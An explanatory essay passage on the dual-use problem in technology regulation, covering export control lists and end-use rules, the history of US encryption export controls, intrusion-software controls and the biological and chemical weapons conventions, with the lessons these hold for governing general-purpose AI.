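# Dual Use and General-Purpose AI: Why the Line Between Civilian and Military Technology Fails, and What Could Replace It

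## What "dual use" means and how controls sort technology

Dual use describes technology, knowledge or research that can serve two kinds of purpose, most often civilian and military. A firm may need a government licence to sell a sensor or a piece of software abroad because the item is dual use, and some research funders pay only for work with civil aims. *The Limits of Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018) quotes the European Commission's definition for trade, which covers any item "which can be used for both civil and military purposes".

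Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree, as *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out, and even very lethal weapons often have peaceful counterparts. Governments have therefore always needed criteria narrower than "dual use" to decide what to restrict. General-purpose AI models make this harder. Such a model can do many tasks, most of which its developer did not choose in advance, so the same product may serve a hospital, a shipping company and an army.

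### Three meanings of the term

The oldest meaning of dual use comes from Cold War trade policy. The United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). Dual use was a nuisance for the officials who ran those restrictions. As te Kulve and Smit (2003) explain in *Civilian-military co-operation strategies in developing new technologies*, a country could obtain sensitive military technology by pretending to buy it for civilian use. This risk also set defence interests against exporters, who lost sales whenever the authorities were cautious.

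After about 1990 the definition of dual use stayed the same, but governments came to see it as an advantage. Defence budgets were shrinking, and they hoped that technology with both military and civilian markets would keep their arms industries advanced at lower cost and make civilian firms more competitive. The Clinton administration therefore launched the Technology Reinvestment Project in early 1993 to develop commercial technologies that the military also needed. *The Dual-Use Dilemma*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Congress approved the project quickly because hopes for it were high, but those hopes also burdened it with objectives it was not designed to achieve. Another programme replaced it at the start of fiscal 1997.

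Molas-Gallart (1997), in *Which way to go?*, found that the older view still existed alongside the industrial one. People concerned with arms control saw dual use as a problem for stopping the spread of advanced weapons, while people concerned with industry saw a chance to get more out of research already paid for. The industrial view is strong again in Europe, where the EU report *Making the most of EU research and innovation investments* calls for closer links between civilian and defence research and cites AI as one reason.

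A third meaning arose in research ethics after 2001, when Australian scientists accidentally made a lethal form of mousepox virus. In this sense, research is dual use if it can be used for both benefit and harm, whether or not the military is involved. *The governance of dual-use research in the EU* (Ulnicane, 2020) describes this as the more general usage today.

The newer distinction between beneficial and harmful uses does not match the older one between civilian and military uses. A reply in *Limits of Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018) gives the example of a pox virus that kills everyone it infects. The virus would be a poor military weapon because nobody could control it after release, but an apocalyptic cult might still use it. Conversely, an army that treats its soldiers' post-traumatic stress with a psychoactive drug is putting the drug to a use that is both military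 and beneficial. A rule that restricts only military uses would therefore cover the army's treatment but not the cult's attack. Some critics would drop the two-way division and instead list the undesirable political, security, intelligence and military uses individually.

### How export controls work

Forty-two states, including the United States, Russia, India and most EU members but not China, agree on common export control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996 as COCOM's successor. Its munitions list has 22 main entries for items specially designed for military use, such as tanks, warships and ammunition. Its dual-use list has nine categories, including special materials, electronics, computers, information security and aerospace. Entries on the dual-use list typically describe an item by its technical characteristics, and exporters compare their products with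 these descriptions. List-based control means restricting an item because it matches a technical description on an official list.

The Arrangement issues no licences. Each state puts the lists into its own law and decides whether to allow a sale. Changes to the lists need consensus, so any member can block one. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that a Russian veto stopped several additions and that a growing number of states, and the EU, then adopted controls on their own. Within the EU, national controls differ but are partly coordinated. The Commission publishes member states' national lists together, most recently in July 2026, and Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that one member state may then require authorisation for exports of items on another's list.

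The same item may be harmless in one place and dangerous in another, so a list of controlled items cannot by itself determine which exports need a licence. BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security in the US Commerce Department, tells new exporters that a licence requirement can depend on the item, the destination, the user and the use. Rules about the user and the use are called end-use controls, and they restrict an item because of its purpose or recipient, whatever the item is. For example, a pump that a dairy can buy freely may need a licence if the buyer makes missiles. Part 744 of the US regulations contains the American end-use controls. The headings in CustomsMobile's *Control Policy* include nuclear, missile, chemical-weapon and biological-weapon work. BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) also covers microprocessors for military users and the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters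 need a licence to supply with specified goods.

When officials see a risk that no published rule yet covers, they can send an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that a specified transaction now needs a licence. The 2001 regulations of BXA, as the bureau was then called, already let officials notify an exporter individually when they saw an unacceptable risk of diversion to nuclear work. *BIS Issues Guidance* (2024), a guide by the law firm Venable, explains that the letter sets out which items or activities it covers and how officials will judge applications, sometimes with a presumption of refusal, and that a company that goes ahead without the licence breaks the law.

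These letters are attractive because they are fast. In 2022 the bureau wrote to chip companies before it published its general rule on chip exports to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The lawyer also pointed out two drawbacks: such restrictions appear on no public list, and they do not treat every company equally. A competitor that has not received a letter may not know that officials consider the product dangerous.

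An export can also take place without anything crossing a border. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in California shows a controlled design to a visiting French colleague, that counts as an export to France. The rule covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which machines run. BIS's *Deemed exports* states that the rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States or naturalised citizens. Most university research is also outside the rule, according to Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*.

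Much research escapes control partly because the regulations (Part 734, reproduced by CustomsMobile) largely exempt information that is already public and the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The exemptions protect open science. They also reflect a practical limit, since refusing one foreigner a document that anyone can read achieves nothing. A government can therefore require a licence for each recipient before publication but mostly cannot afterwards.

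### Why some technologies are harder to control than others

States have managed to limit battleships and nuclear weapons programmes but not cyber weapons, which is odd if nearly everything is dual use. Vaynman and Volpe try to explain the difference with two properties of a technology.

One is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions come from separate production processes, where their owners put them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no freighter carries, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. When military and civilian versions look alike, a state needs much closer monitoring to catch cheating.

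The other property is integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more integrated a technology is, the more secrets an inspection can reveal. An inspector in a drone factory may learn about many weapons outside the treaty and about valuable commercial designs, while an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about the host country's tanks or its car industry.

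Crossing the two properties gives four predictions about arms control agreements.

| Technology | Obstacle to agreement | Predicted prospects | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | Little from the technology itself | Best | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | Cheating is hard to detect | Modest, with intrusive inspection | Nuclear and chemical technology |
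| Easy to distinguish, wide use | Inspection gives away other secrets | Modest, with limited inspection or none | Warships, aircraft |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | Both problems at once | Worst: a "dead zone" | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology |

Vaynman and Volpe checked these predictions against 24 weapon technologies and 29 episodes. The most persuasive cases involve technologies that moved from one row to another. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. At the time, Soviet space rockets and missiles shared boosters and launch sites, so Washington wanted to inspect both. Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space launchers had grown larger and still flew from well-known surface pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

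Satellites, by contrast, became harder to classify as civilian or military. Early ones did a few recognisable jobs. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it or to wreck it, and by then both armies and businesses depended on space systems. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement.

This is good evidence that the two properties matter, but it doesn't show that they decide the outcome. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their comparison sets aside politics and the balance of power, and the most favourable row of the table rests on only two technologies. There is also an agreement inside the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, although it lacks the means of verification.

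Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone as well. They argue that any sign of a military purpose would be deep inside the system, so verification would require access to its inner workings. States would refuse that access because they use the same methods in so many of their other weapons and products. Their cases give me no reason to doubt the direction of that argument.

Their placement of AI is still an extrapolation from their theory, since no past case in their data tests it directly. The data set excludes technologies that only enable or improve other weapons, such as electricity, and they describe AI as one of these enabling technologies.

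In a later chapter, published in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), they soften this verdict a little. They still call efforts to control AI itself hopeless, but argue that governments could make military AI easier to recognise by requiring separate hardware, isolated networks or a verifiable digital mark. Their precedent is the missile silos, which planners built to help missiles survive an attack, but which also happened to make the missiles identifiable. The comparison is imperfect because armies had a strong reason of their own to build silos, whereas a state trying to hide a military model would want to leave the mark off.

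Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the same volume, is more hopeful about the largest AI systems, because they need many advanced chips, which inspectors could count. He concedes that outward signals alone are unlikely to reveal whether the chips are doing civilian or military work. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, likewise places large computing clusters between the missile silo and the fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A cluster's building is easy to see, but it is hard to tell what the work inside is for.

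An official who reviews export licence applications has much the same problem as an inspector who verifies an arms treaty. She has to tell one use of a technology from another, and the applicant often wants to keep secret the information she needs to do so.

### Three tests and four tasks

Vaynman and Volpe suggest avoiding the dead zone by policing what states do with a technology rather than whether they possess it. They note that this allows a response only after the damage is done. Acting early is also difficult because of the Collingridge dilemma, which Ulnicane summarises. When a technology is new, regulators know too little about it to write good rules, but by the time they know enough, its users depend on it and change is hard.

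Any category for sorting technology, whether "munition", "civil research" or "dangerous model", therefore has to meet three conditions. Officials must be able to apply it before harm occurs. It must separate dangerous cases from harmless ones. And someone must be able to enforce it, which requires both the information to classify a case and the power to act on that classification.

Tanks are well suited to a munitions list because they are recognisable before anyone fires them, few civilians want one, and customs officers can find them. For items such as pumps and microprocessors, purpose separates civilian from military goods much better than any technical description, but controls based on purpose are hard to enforce because officials see only the purpose the buyer declares. A private letter to one exporter can arrive in time, but a rival may still be able to sell the same product.

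Four tasks that a general-purpose AI model can do show how these tests bear on AI.

- **Finding a flaw in software.** The program's owner wants to repair the flaw and an intruder wants to get in through it. Both begin with the same search.
- **Designing a protein.** The result may be a medicine or a toxin. Vaynman and Volpe warn that someone could turn AI models for drug discovery to engineering pathogens, with no outward sign at the laboratory.
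- **Describing objects in satellite images.** A relief agency counts trucks on a road to plan deliveries, and an artillery unit counts them to choose targets.
- **Translating a text.** Nearly all of this is harmless, yet intelligence services also translate the messages they intercept.

Whether a technology counts as dual use depends partly on which meaning of the term a rule adopts. Translation is dual use in the civil and military sense, since every army needs it, but few people would call it dangerous research. Protein design may matter less to an army than to a terrorist, and it is among the first things a biosecurity specialist would worry about. A single model can do both, so a rule that keeps the model from a foreign buyer because it can design proteins also denies that buyer its use for translation.

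## Encryption: from munition to ordinary software

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks and armies use it to protect payments and orders, often with the same mathematics. Until the end of 1996, the United States treated most encryption products as munitions, alongside tanks and warships. Today an American company can sell a phone with very strong encryption in most of the world without a licence. In between, officials tried to separate military from civilian encryption by function, strength and customer. Strength most clearly failed as a test, while function and customer still matter in the current rules.

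### Why encryption was a munition

Classifying encryption as a munition made sense at first. Diffie and Landau write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005) that governments bought nearly all cryptographic equipment after 1945. Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without arranging a key beforehand. He and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to gain from freer exports, and their account leans towards industry.

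In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published method for protecting its own unclassified data, and companies around the world began using it. Academics developed public-key methods in the same decade. Businesses also needed encryption as computers began to exchange information with no person at either end to recognise a voice.

The law was slow to follow. The State Department's munitions list covered any product with the "capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". At Congress's request, a panel of experts, most with security clearances, examined the policy. Its report, the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), describes how differently the government treated munitions and dual-use items. For a munition, the State Department could take as long as it liked to decide, refuse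 on very general grounds and ignore whether a foreign firm sold the same thing. No court could review the decision. For a dual-use item, the Commerce Department had 120 days, needed specific grounds for refusal and had to consider foreign availability.

A munitions licence also had to name the final customer. That is reasonable for a warship, but software companies sell through resellers and often don't know who the final customer is. Approval took weeks or months, longer than many buyers would wait.

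The security agencies accepted these costs to protect signals intelligence, the interception of other governments' communications. Much of what the United States knows about those governments comes from this interception, and encryption threatens to end it. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their access would decline in the long run, but the National Research Council found that they wanted to delay the decline. The licensing process also let the government examine new products and influence their design.

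The controls also had a large effect inside the United States, although no American law restricted encryption at home. Diffie and Landau point out that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making two versions of a product was expensive, and a stronger domestic version would have shown foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Many companies therefore sold the weaker, exportable version to everyone.

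### Exceptions for identity checks and banks

Encryption methods can hide a message, but they can also prove who sent it or show that nobody has altered it. The agencies had little objection to the last two uses, and between 1987 and 1990 the government moved products limited to them onto the Commerce list.

This was a sensible line, but some products fell on both sides of it. Kerberos, a program that checks the identity of users on a network, could encrypt connections as a secondary feature. Most sites that distributed Kerberos first removed all its cryptographic code, including the part that did the permitted identity checks, because they feared breaking the export rules. The National Research Council also heard from a company that had stripped every cryptographic function from a product, apparently without knowing that some were exempt.

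Officials even claimed control over software that contained no cryptography but had a "socket" into which a user could insert some. The published rules did not mention such products.

Banks had their own exception. A product intended only for banking or money transactions could have encryption of any strength, because the authorities accepted that the world's financial system needed it. Banks were also the main customers for encryption when the exception began. The exception became less workable as trade moved online, because shops, suppliers and customers would soon be sending payment details in ordinary messages. An exception for financial traffic therefore had to become either very broad or of little use.

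The government also tended to approve strong encryption for American-controlled companies abroad, though it had published no rule guaranteeing approval. Approval was difficult for one multinational because its support offices in China included a site owned by a Chinese company. Chinese nationals apparently broke into that site and copied paper documents and computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage from the stolen files. In this case, the export control probably harmed an American company without protecting any American intelligence source.

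### Forty bits and fifty-six bits

Officials tried to classify software that kept ordinary messages secret as civilian or military by the strength of its encryption. Diffie and Landau compare this to sorting guns by calibre, where small arms have civilian uses and artillery does not. The comparison fails because a system good enough to protect a billion-dollar transfer can also protect a top-secret message.

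If an encryption method has no other flaw, its strength depends on the length of the key, measured in bits. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts American signals intelligence, agreed with the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security on quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. The State Department checked compliance by sending the maker some test data and a random key, then comparing the encrypted result with the correct answer.

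The 40-bit limit was therefore easy to apply before a sale and easy to enforce, but it may not have separated dangerous encryption from harmless encryption. The National Research Council could find no analytical basis for the number and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

The simplest attack on an encrypted message is to try every key. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key, the length DES uses, has 2^56, or about 72,000 trillion, which is 65,536 times as many.

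In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, built a machine to show how little protection 56-bit keys offered. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) gives the machine's average speed as 88.8 billion keys a second. At roughly 90 billion keys a second, it could try all 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys in about 12 seconds. There are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys, so trying them all would take about 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

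| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9.3 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^20 years |

On average, an attacker finds the key halfway through the search, so the expected times are half of these. EFF was luckier in a public contest in July 1998, when its machine found a DES key after 56 hours, having searched 24.8% of the possibilities. EFF (1999) reported that six months later the same machine and nearly 100,000 ordinary computers together broke another DES message in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

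Encryption at the 40-bit limit had been broken earlier and with less effort. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days. A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same in January 1996 with a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second.

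EFF's machine cost under $250,000, roughly three times as much, and was about 100,000 times as fast. Two and a half years of general progress in computing cannot explain that gap. Most of it came from the machine's design, which used about 1,500 custom chips that did little except test keys. A fixed key length therefore relied on an assumption about the cost of each guess, and a small team could change that cost quickly. Compute thresholds for AI models rely on a similar assumption, since they use a count of arithmetic operations as a proxy for what a model can do.

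At a congressional hearing in June 1997, FBI director Louis Freeh asked the NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would take to break one message. Crowell answered that it would take 7,000 years if the message was encrypted with a 64-bit key. At the speed of EFF's machine, it would take at most six and a half years. Crowell's figure may have been right for a Cray, but a serious attacker had no reason to use one.

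Businesses needed keys far longer than 40 bits. Product plans have to stay secret for years, and personnel records for longer. In 1996 a group of cryptographers recommended keys of at least 90 bits for data that needed protection for 20 years. Longer keys also cost almost nothing extra to use. Diffie and Landau write that by the late 1990s customers had come to expect 128 bits and saw no reason to accept less.

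The agencies, on the other hand, had reason to dislike even 40-bit keys. An interception system has to filter messages in a fraction of a second, which it can do only if it can read them. At an average of six seconds per key, a machine as fast as EFF's could open about 14,000 messages a day, a negligible share of the world's traffic. If few people encrypt, encryption marks a message as interesting, but if many do, even weakly, the interceptor must store a great mass of material without knowing what is in it. A 40-bit key was therefore too weak for a company with secrets to keep but, in wide use, too strong for an agency that listened to everyone, and no other key length would have satisfied both.

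The government's alternative was to allow strong encryption but keep the ability to decrypt it. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper system, which used 80-bit keys. Federal agencies would hold copies of the keys, giving them access to encrypted communications. Few customers wanted it. Later "key recovery" proposals had the same aim.

### When the product is a text

Officials could at least inspect a packaged product before it left the country. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which used keys far longer than the export limit, and gave it to friends. It was soon available worldwide on the internet. Federal prosecutors in San Jose investigated whether Zimmermann had exported PGP illegally. He maintained that he had not put it on the internet himself, and prosecutors announced on 11 January 1996 that they were dropping the case, as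 IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) records.

The prosecutor gave no reason for dropping the case and stressed that the law had not changed, according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*. One likely consideration was that MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that was easy to scan back into a computer file. The government did not challenge the book. It maintained that the same code could be exported freely on paper but needed a licence on a disk, which was a hard position to defend.

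Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, challenged that position. He wanted to publish his code online and argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, entitled him to do so without asking permission. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a district judge ruled for Bernstein in August 1997 but suspended her order during the appeal, and the appeals court upheld her decision in May 1999.

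Judge Fletcher, writing for the appeals court, treated the export rules as a requirement to get a license before publishing, which American courts permit only under strict conditions. The court held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has heard it, because they burdened scientific expression, gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

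The victory did not last as a precedent. The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. The government issued new export rules in the meantime and persuaded the court that the dispute was over.

A second case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), produced a firmer but narrower ruling. Peter Junger, a law professor, had lost in a district court that considered source code too functional to be protected as speech. The appeals court reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules without deciding whether those rules were constitutional. Neither case settled whether AI model weights, which people don't read as text, are protected speech.

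The courts therefore made controls on published code legally risky without abolishing encryption controls, and the government had good reason to change the rules before the Supreme Court could rule on them.

### From the State Department to near-freedom

In November 1996, President Clinton ordered that commercial encryption move from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list (Clinton, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1996). Products specifically designed or adapted for military use stayed on the munitions list. The rule carrying out the order is dated 30 December 1996 (Bureau of Export Administration, *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls*, 2002).

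The move formally recognised encryption as dual use, but it did not loosen export controls much at first. Licensing staff moved from the State Department to Commerce along with the files. For two years, companies could export DES products fairly easily only if they promised to develop key recovery. In September 1998, two months after EFF had broken a 56-bit key, the government dropped that condition and relaxed the rules for 56-bit products generally. It also allowed exports of any key length to certain customers, including American subsidiaries, insurers, health organisations and online merchants, so the type of customer was already starting to matter more than key length.

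By then the two sides had argued for years about whether the controls worked. Supporters said that much of the traffic intercepted around the world was still unencrypted and that American products dominated the market. Critics cited a survey by Trusted Information Systems that had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The National Research Council thought both sides had a point. In its view, the controls had slowed the spread of encryption, because few foreign companies built it into ordinary software as American firms could, but had no effect on major powers, which made their own.

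The panel cautioned that the supporters' evidence, the rarity of encryption abroad, might reflect a general lack of interest in security, since few people used encryption in the United States either, where it was legal. This seems right, although the controls had also weakened the encryption Americans could buy, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The panel recommended looser controls and judged that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm.

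Pressure on the administration grew in 1999. A bill to limit its power over encryption exports had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. European governments had learned more about Echelon, an American-led interception network, and became less willing to restrict the technology that would protect them from it. The Pentagon wanted to buy cheaper commercial software, which would be secure enough only if manufacturers could sell the same secure version abroad.

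Open-source software, whose source code anyone may copy and change, posed a more basic problem because export controls were designed for finished products with identifiable manufacturers. If an operating system left the United States without encryption, foreign programmers outside American jurisdiction could add it.

The agencies' own arguments may also have weakened their position. Officials publicly justified their need to read messages by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. Those are targets for the police, who can seek a court order for one suspect. Policy proposals shifted from mass interception of foreign traffic towards police needs, and Diffie and Landau think the intelligence agencies lost interest in defending the proposals.

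The new rule, announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000), took effect in January 2000. It let companies export encryption of any key length to any non-government customer in nearly every country after a technical review. Products sold widely at retail could go to governments as well. After the EU freed trade in encryption among its members and close partners, the United States followed with the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which dropped the distinction between government and other customers for EU members and eight other countries.

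The attacks of 11 September 2001 tested the new policy within two years. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption but found no support from the administration or his colleagues, and he gave up after several weeks.

### What the present rules still control

Encryption now falls under Category 5, Part 2 of the Commerce Control List, which covers information security. BIS states that there is no "unexportable" level of encryption under ENC, its main licence exception for these products. Items specially designed for military or intelligence use remain on the munitions list.

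The 56-bit figure is still used, but it now marks where control begins. BIS guidance describes the main entry, 5A002, as covering encryption for confidentiality with keys "in excess of 56 bits", which includes practically every modern product. The exception for identity checks and digital signatures also remains. BIS's *Crypto for data confidentiality* also places copy protection, entertainment and medical records outside 5A002.

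The rules then release most products. Under what exporters call the mass-market note, a product largely escapes encryption controls if the public can buy it freely from ordinary sellers, users cannot easily change its encryption, and they can install it without much help. Phones and web browsers qualify. In 2002 BIS extended this treatment to products with keys longer than 64 bits, subject to a 30-day review. Manufacturers can now classify most such products themselves and ship them immediately. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021) reports that a March 2021 rule also ended prior review for many mass-market chips and software tools.

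The mass-market note sorts products on an unusual premise, that a government cannot keep a product from foreign armies once any shop will sell it to them. The premise holds even if a phone's encryption is strong and armies want it.

For products outside the note, exporters rely mainly on Licence Exception ENC, whose terms depend partly on the customer. BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, in the version dated 4 February 2025, lets companies sell many products to anyone outside embargoed countries after classifying them. It is stricter about network infrastructure, such as a system that encrypts at least 250 megabits of long-distance traffic a second with keys longer than 80 bits. Outside a list of favoured countries, a company may sell that equipment to private firms and "less sensitive" government bodies after a 30-day wait, but needs a licence to sell it to more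 sensitive government bodies. Companies also need a licence to sell tools for breaking encryption to government customers, even in the favoured countries.

These details show that the remaining controls still serve intelligence interests. A foreign ministry's staff may buy American phones with strong encryption, but a company needs permission to sell the ministry a system to encrypt its national network. Diffie and Landau noted in 2000 that national communications systems were the main target of American interception, and the rules are still stricter for those systems. The official who reviews classification requests and reports is based at Fort Meade, the NSA's headquarters. The controls also keep the government informed about new products, one of the two purposes officials had given for the munitions rules.

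Even this performance limit can become outdated, as many household internet connections now exceed 250 megabits a second. A rule that combines a technical limit with a type of customer is more durable than the 40-bit rule, because an outdated limit blocks only some government sales rather than weakening everyone's security. It is harder to enforce, however, because an exporter has to work out whether a partly state-owned telephone company counts as a government, a problem Diffie and Landau identified from the start.

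According to BIS's *Encryption items*, publicly available encryption source code is not subject to the export regulations. Its publisher has to email BIS and the Fort Meade coordinator only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means methods that no recognised standards body has adopted or published. Before the 2021 rule, publishers had to give notice even for standard methods. A free app can also fall outside the regulations once its maker has classified it. According to BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, a company that builds published code into a new product for sale still has to classify that product.

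The encryption text has been stable for some years. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) amended the same parts of the regulations in November 2026, but its summary lists changes only to controls on chips and data centres. Britain has gone further in dropping encryption as a separate licensing category. It stopped issuing special open licences for cryptographic goods on 1 December 2026, and Military Technologies' *UK stops issuing cryptographic open export licences* (2026) reports that exporters must now apply for either a military or a dual-use licence, depending on the item.

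### Intrusion software

A similar dispute began in 2013 over software that breaks into computers. European companies such as Hacking Team and Gamma had sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. In December of that year, Wassenaar Arrangement members agreed to control the trade. Human rights groups supported the decision, which was rare for an export control and very different from the encryption debate.

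Wassenaar defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that the program would run instructions from outside. The definition excluded debuggers, copy protection and tools that owners install to track their devices.

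The members controlled the equipment and software used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. For spyware, this meant the console from which a police officer directs the program on a suspect's phone. The members did not control intrusion software itself, because anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop might then have become an exporter.

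Security researchers objected that the definition described their own work. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get past a device's defences and run a command. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks with much the same tools as criminals. Some protective software also changes how other programs run. The control on technology caused the most alarm, because a researcher might need a licence before explaining a new exploit to a foreign software maker so that it could fix the flaw.

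In May 2015, BIS proposed applying the control. The proposal would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with few exceptions. By default, BIS would have refused applications involving exploits for flaws unknown to the software's maker. Under the deemed export rule, a conversation between two colleagues in one American office could also have needed a licence. Google warned that it might have to apply for thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands.

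BIS wanted to close a gap in its controls, not to stop defensive research. Encryption rules already covered many of the products, including the network penetration tools that still appear in ENC, but they missed tools that raised the same concern without using encryption. Some control was also clearly needed. In July 2015, while BIS was still taking comments, intruders published Hacking Team's internal files, which showed dealings with Sudan and Ethiopia.

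BIS abandoned the proposal after hundreds of critical comments, and in 2016 the United States reopened negotiations at Wassenaar. The members agreed on changes in December 2017. They exempted technology exchanged to report a vulnerability to those responsible for fixing it, or to respond to a cyber attack. They also replaced the broad wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software with "command and control", which fits a spyware console much better than a researcher's test program.

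The United States adopted the revised control in October 2021, eight years after the original agreement, and it took effect in March 2022. A new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, allows sales to most countries without a licence. It excludes most government customers in countries that raise security concerns. It also restricts sales to private customers in some of those countries, including China and Russia. There are allowances for vulnerability reports and incident response.

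Exporters also may not use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without permission from the system's owner, operator or administrator. This test of purpose separates penetration testers from criminal intruders better than any description of the software could, because both may use identical code. But like other end-use controls, it is hard to enforce when the buyer lies about the purpose.

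## Synthetic biology: from lists of pathogens to research of concern

Synthetic biology is the design and building of genes, proteins and organisms, often from DNA that a company makes to order. Its civilian and military uses have always been hard to separate. A laboratory that develops an anthrax vaccine has to grow anthrax and infect animals with it, whether the vaccine is for soldiers or for cattle, and a weapons laboratory would do the same. An official can therefore learn little about how dangerous a project is from knowing that it is civilian.

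### A ban by purpose

The American rule on hacking tools, which depends on whether a computer's owner has agreed to the intrusion, resembles a much older rule in arms control. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this rule, which names no microbe, the general purpose criterion, a term unrelated to general-purpose AI. Under it, a clinic may keep botulinum toxin to treat muscle spasms, but a state could not justify making kilograms of the toxin for medical use.

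The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 works the same way. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The treaty's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what states must declare and what inspectors visit, not what is illegal. The nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018 came from a family that the schedules did not name until 2020, yet making it as a weapon was already a violation. Chlorine is on no schedule because waterworks need it, but it became a chemical weapon when Syrian forces dropped it on the town of Saraqib in 2018.

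A ban based on purpose still applies when someone invents a new agent, but purpose is hard to prove. The quantity of material is sometimes evidence of it. UN inspectors reported in 1995 that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium for microbes in 1988, while its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq admitted that summer that it had run a biological weapons programme.

Inspectors usually have less to find, because living agents multiply and a state can keep a tiny stock and grow more when it wants them. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* adds that a state can destroy its agents quickly, which makes even short-notice inspections less useful. It quotes the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos, who concludes that nobody can verify this treaty as accurately as the nuclear ones. The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then ran the largest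 biological weapons programme in history, partly inside a nominally civilian pharmaceutical agency.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Talks on a verification system failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, and member states did not agree to set up a new working group until 2022 (Lele and Malygina, 2024).

### Mousepox and the seven experiments

The treaties also gave no guidance when a scientist with good intentions got a dangerous result. The mousepox team in Canberra wanted a virus that would make mice infertile, because mice periodically overrun Australian grain farms. Their altered virus instead killed many mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox or had been vaccinated against it. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, so readers could ask whether the same change to the smallpox virus would defeat the vaccine.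 The team hesitated before publishing in early 2001.

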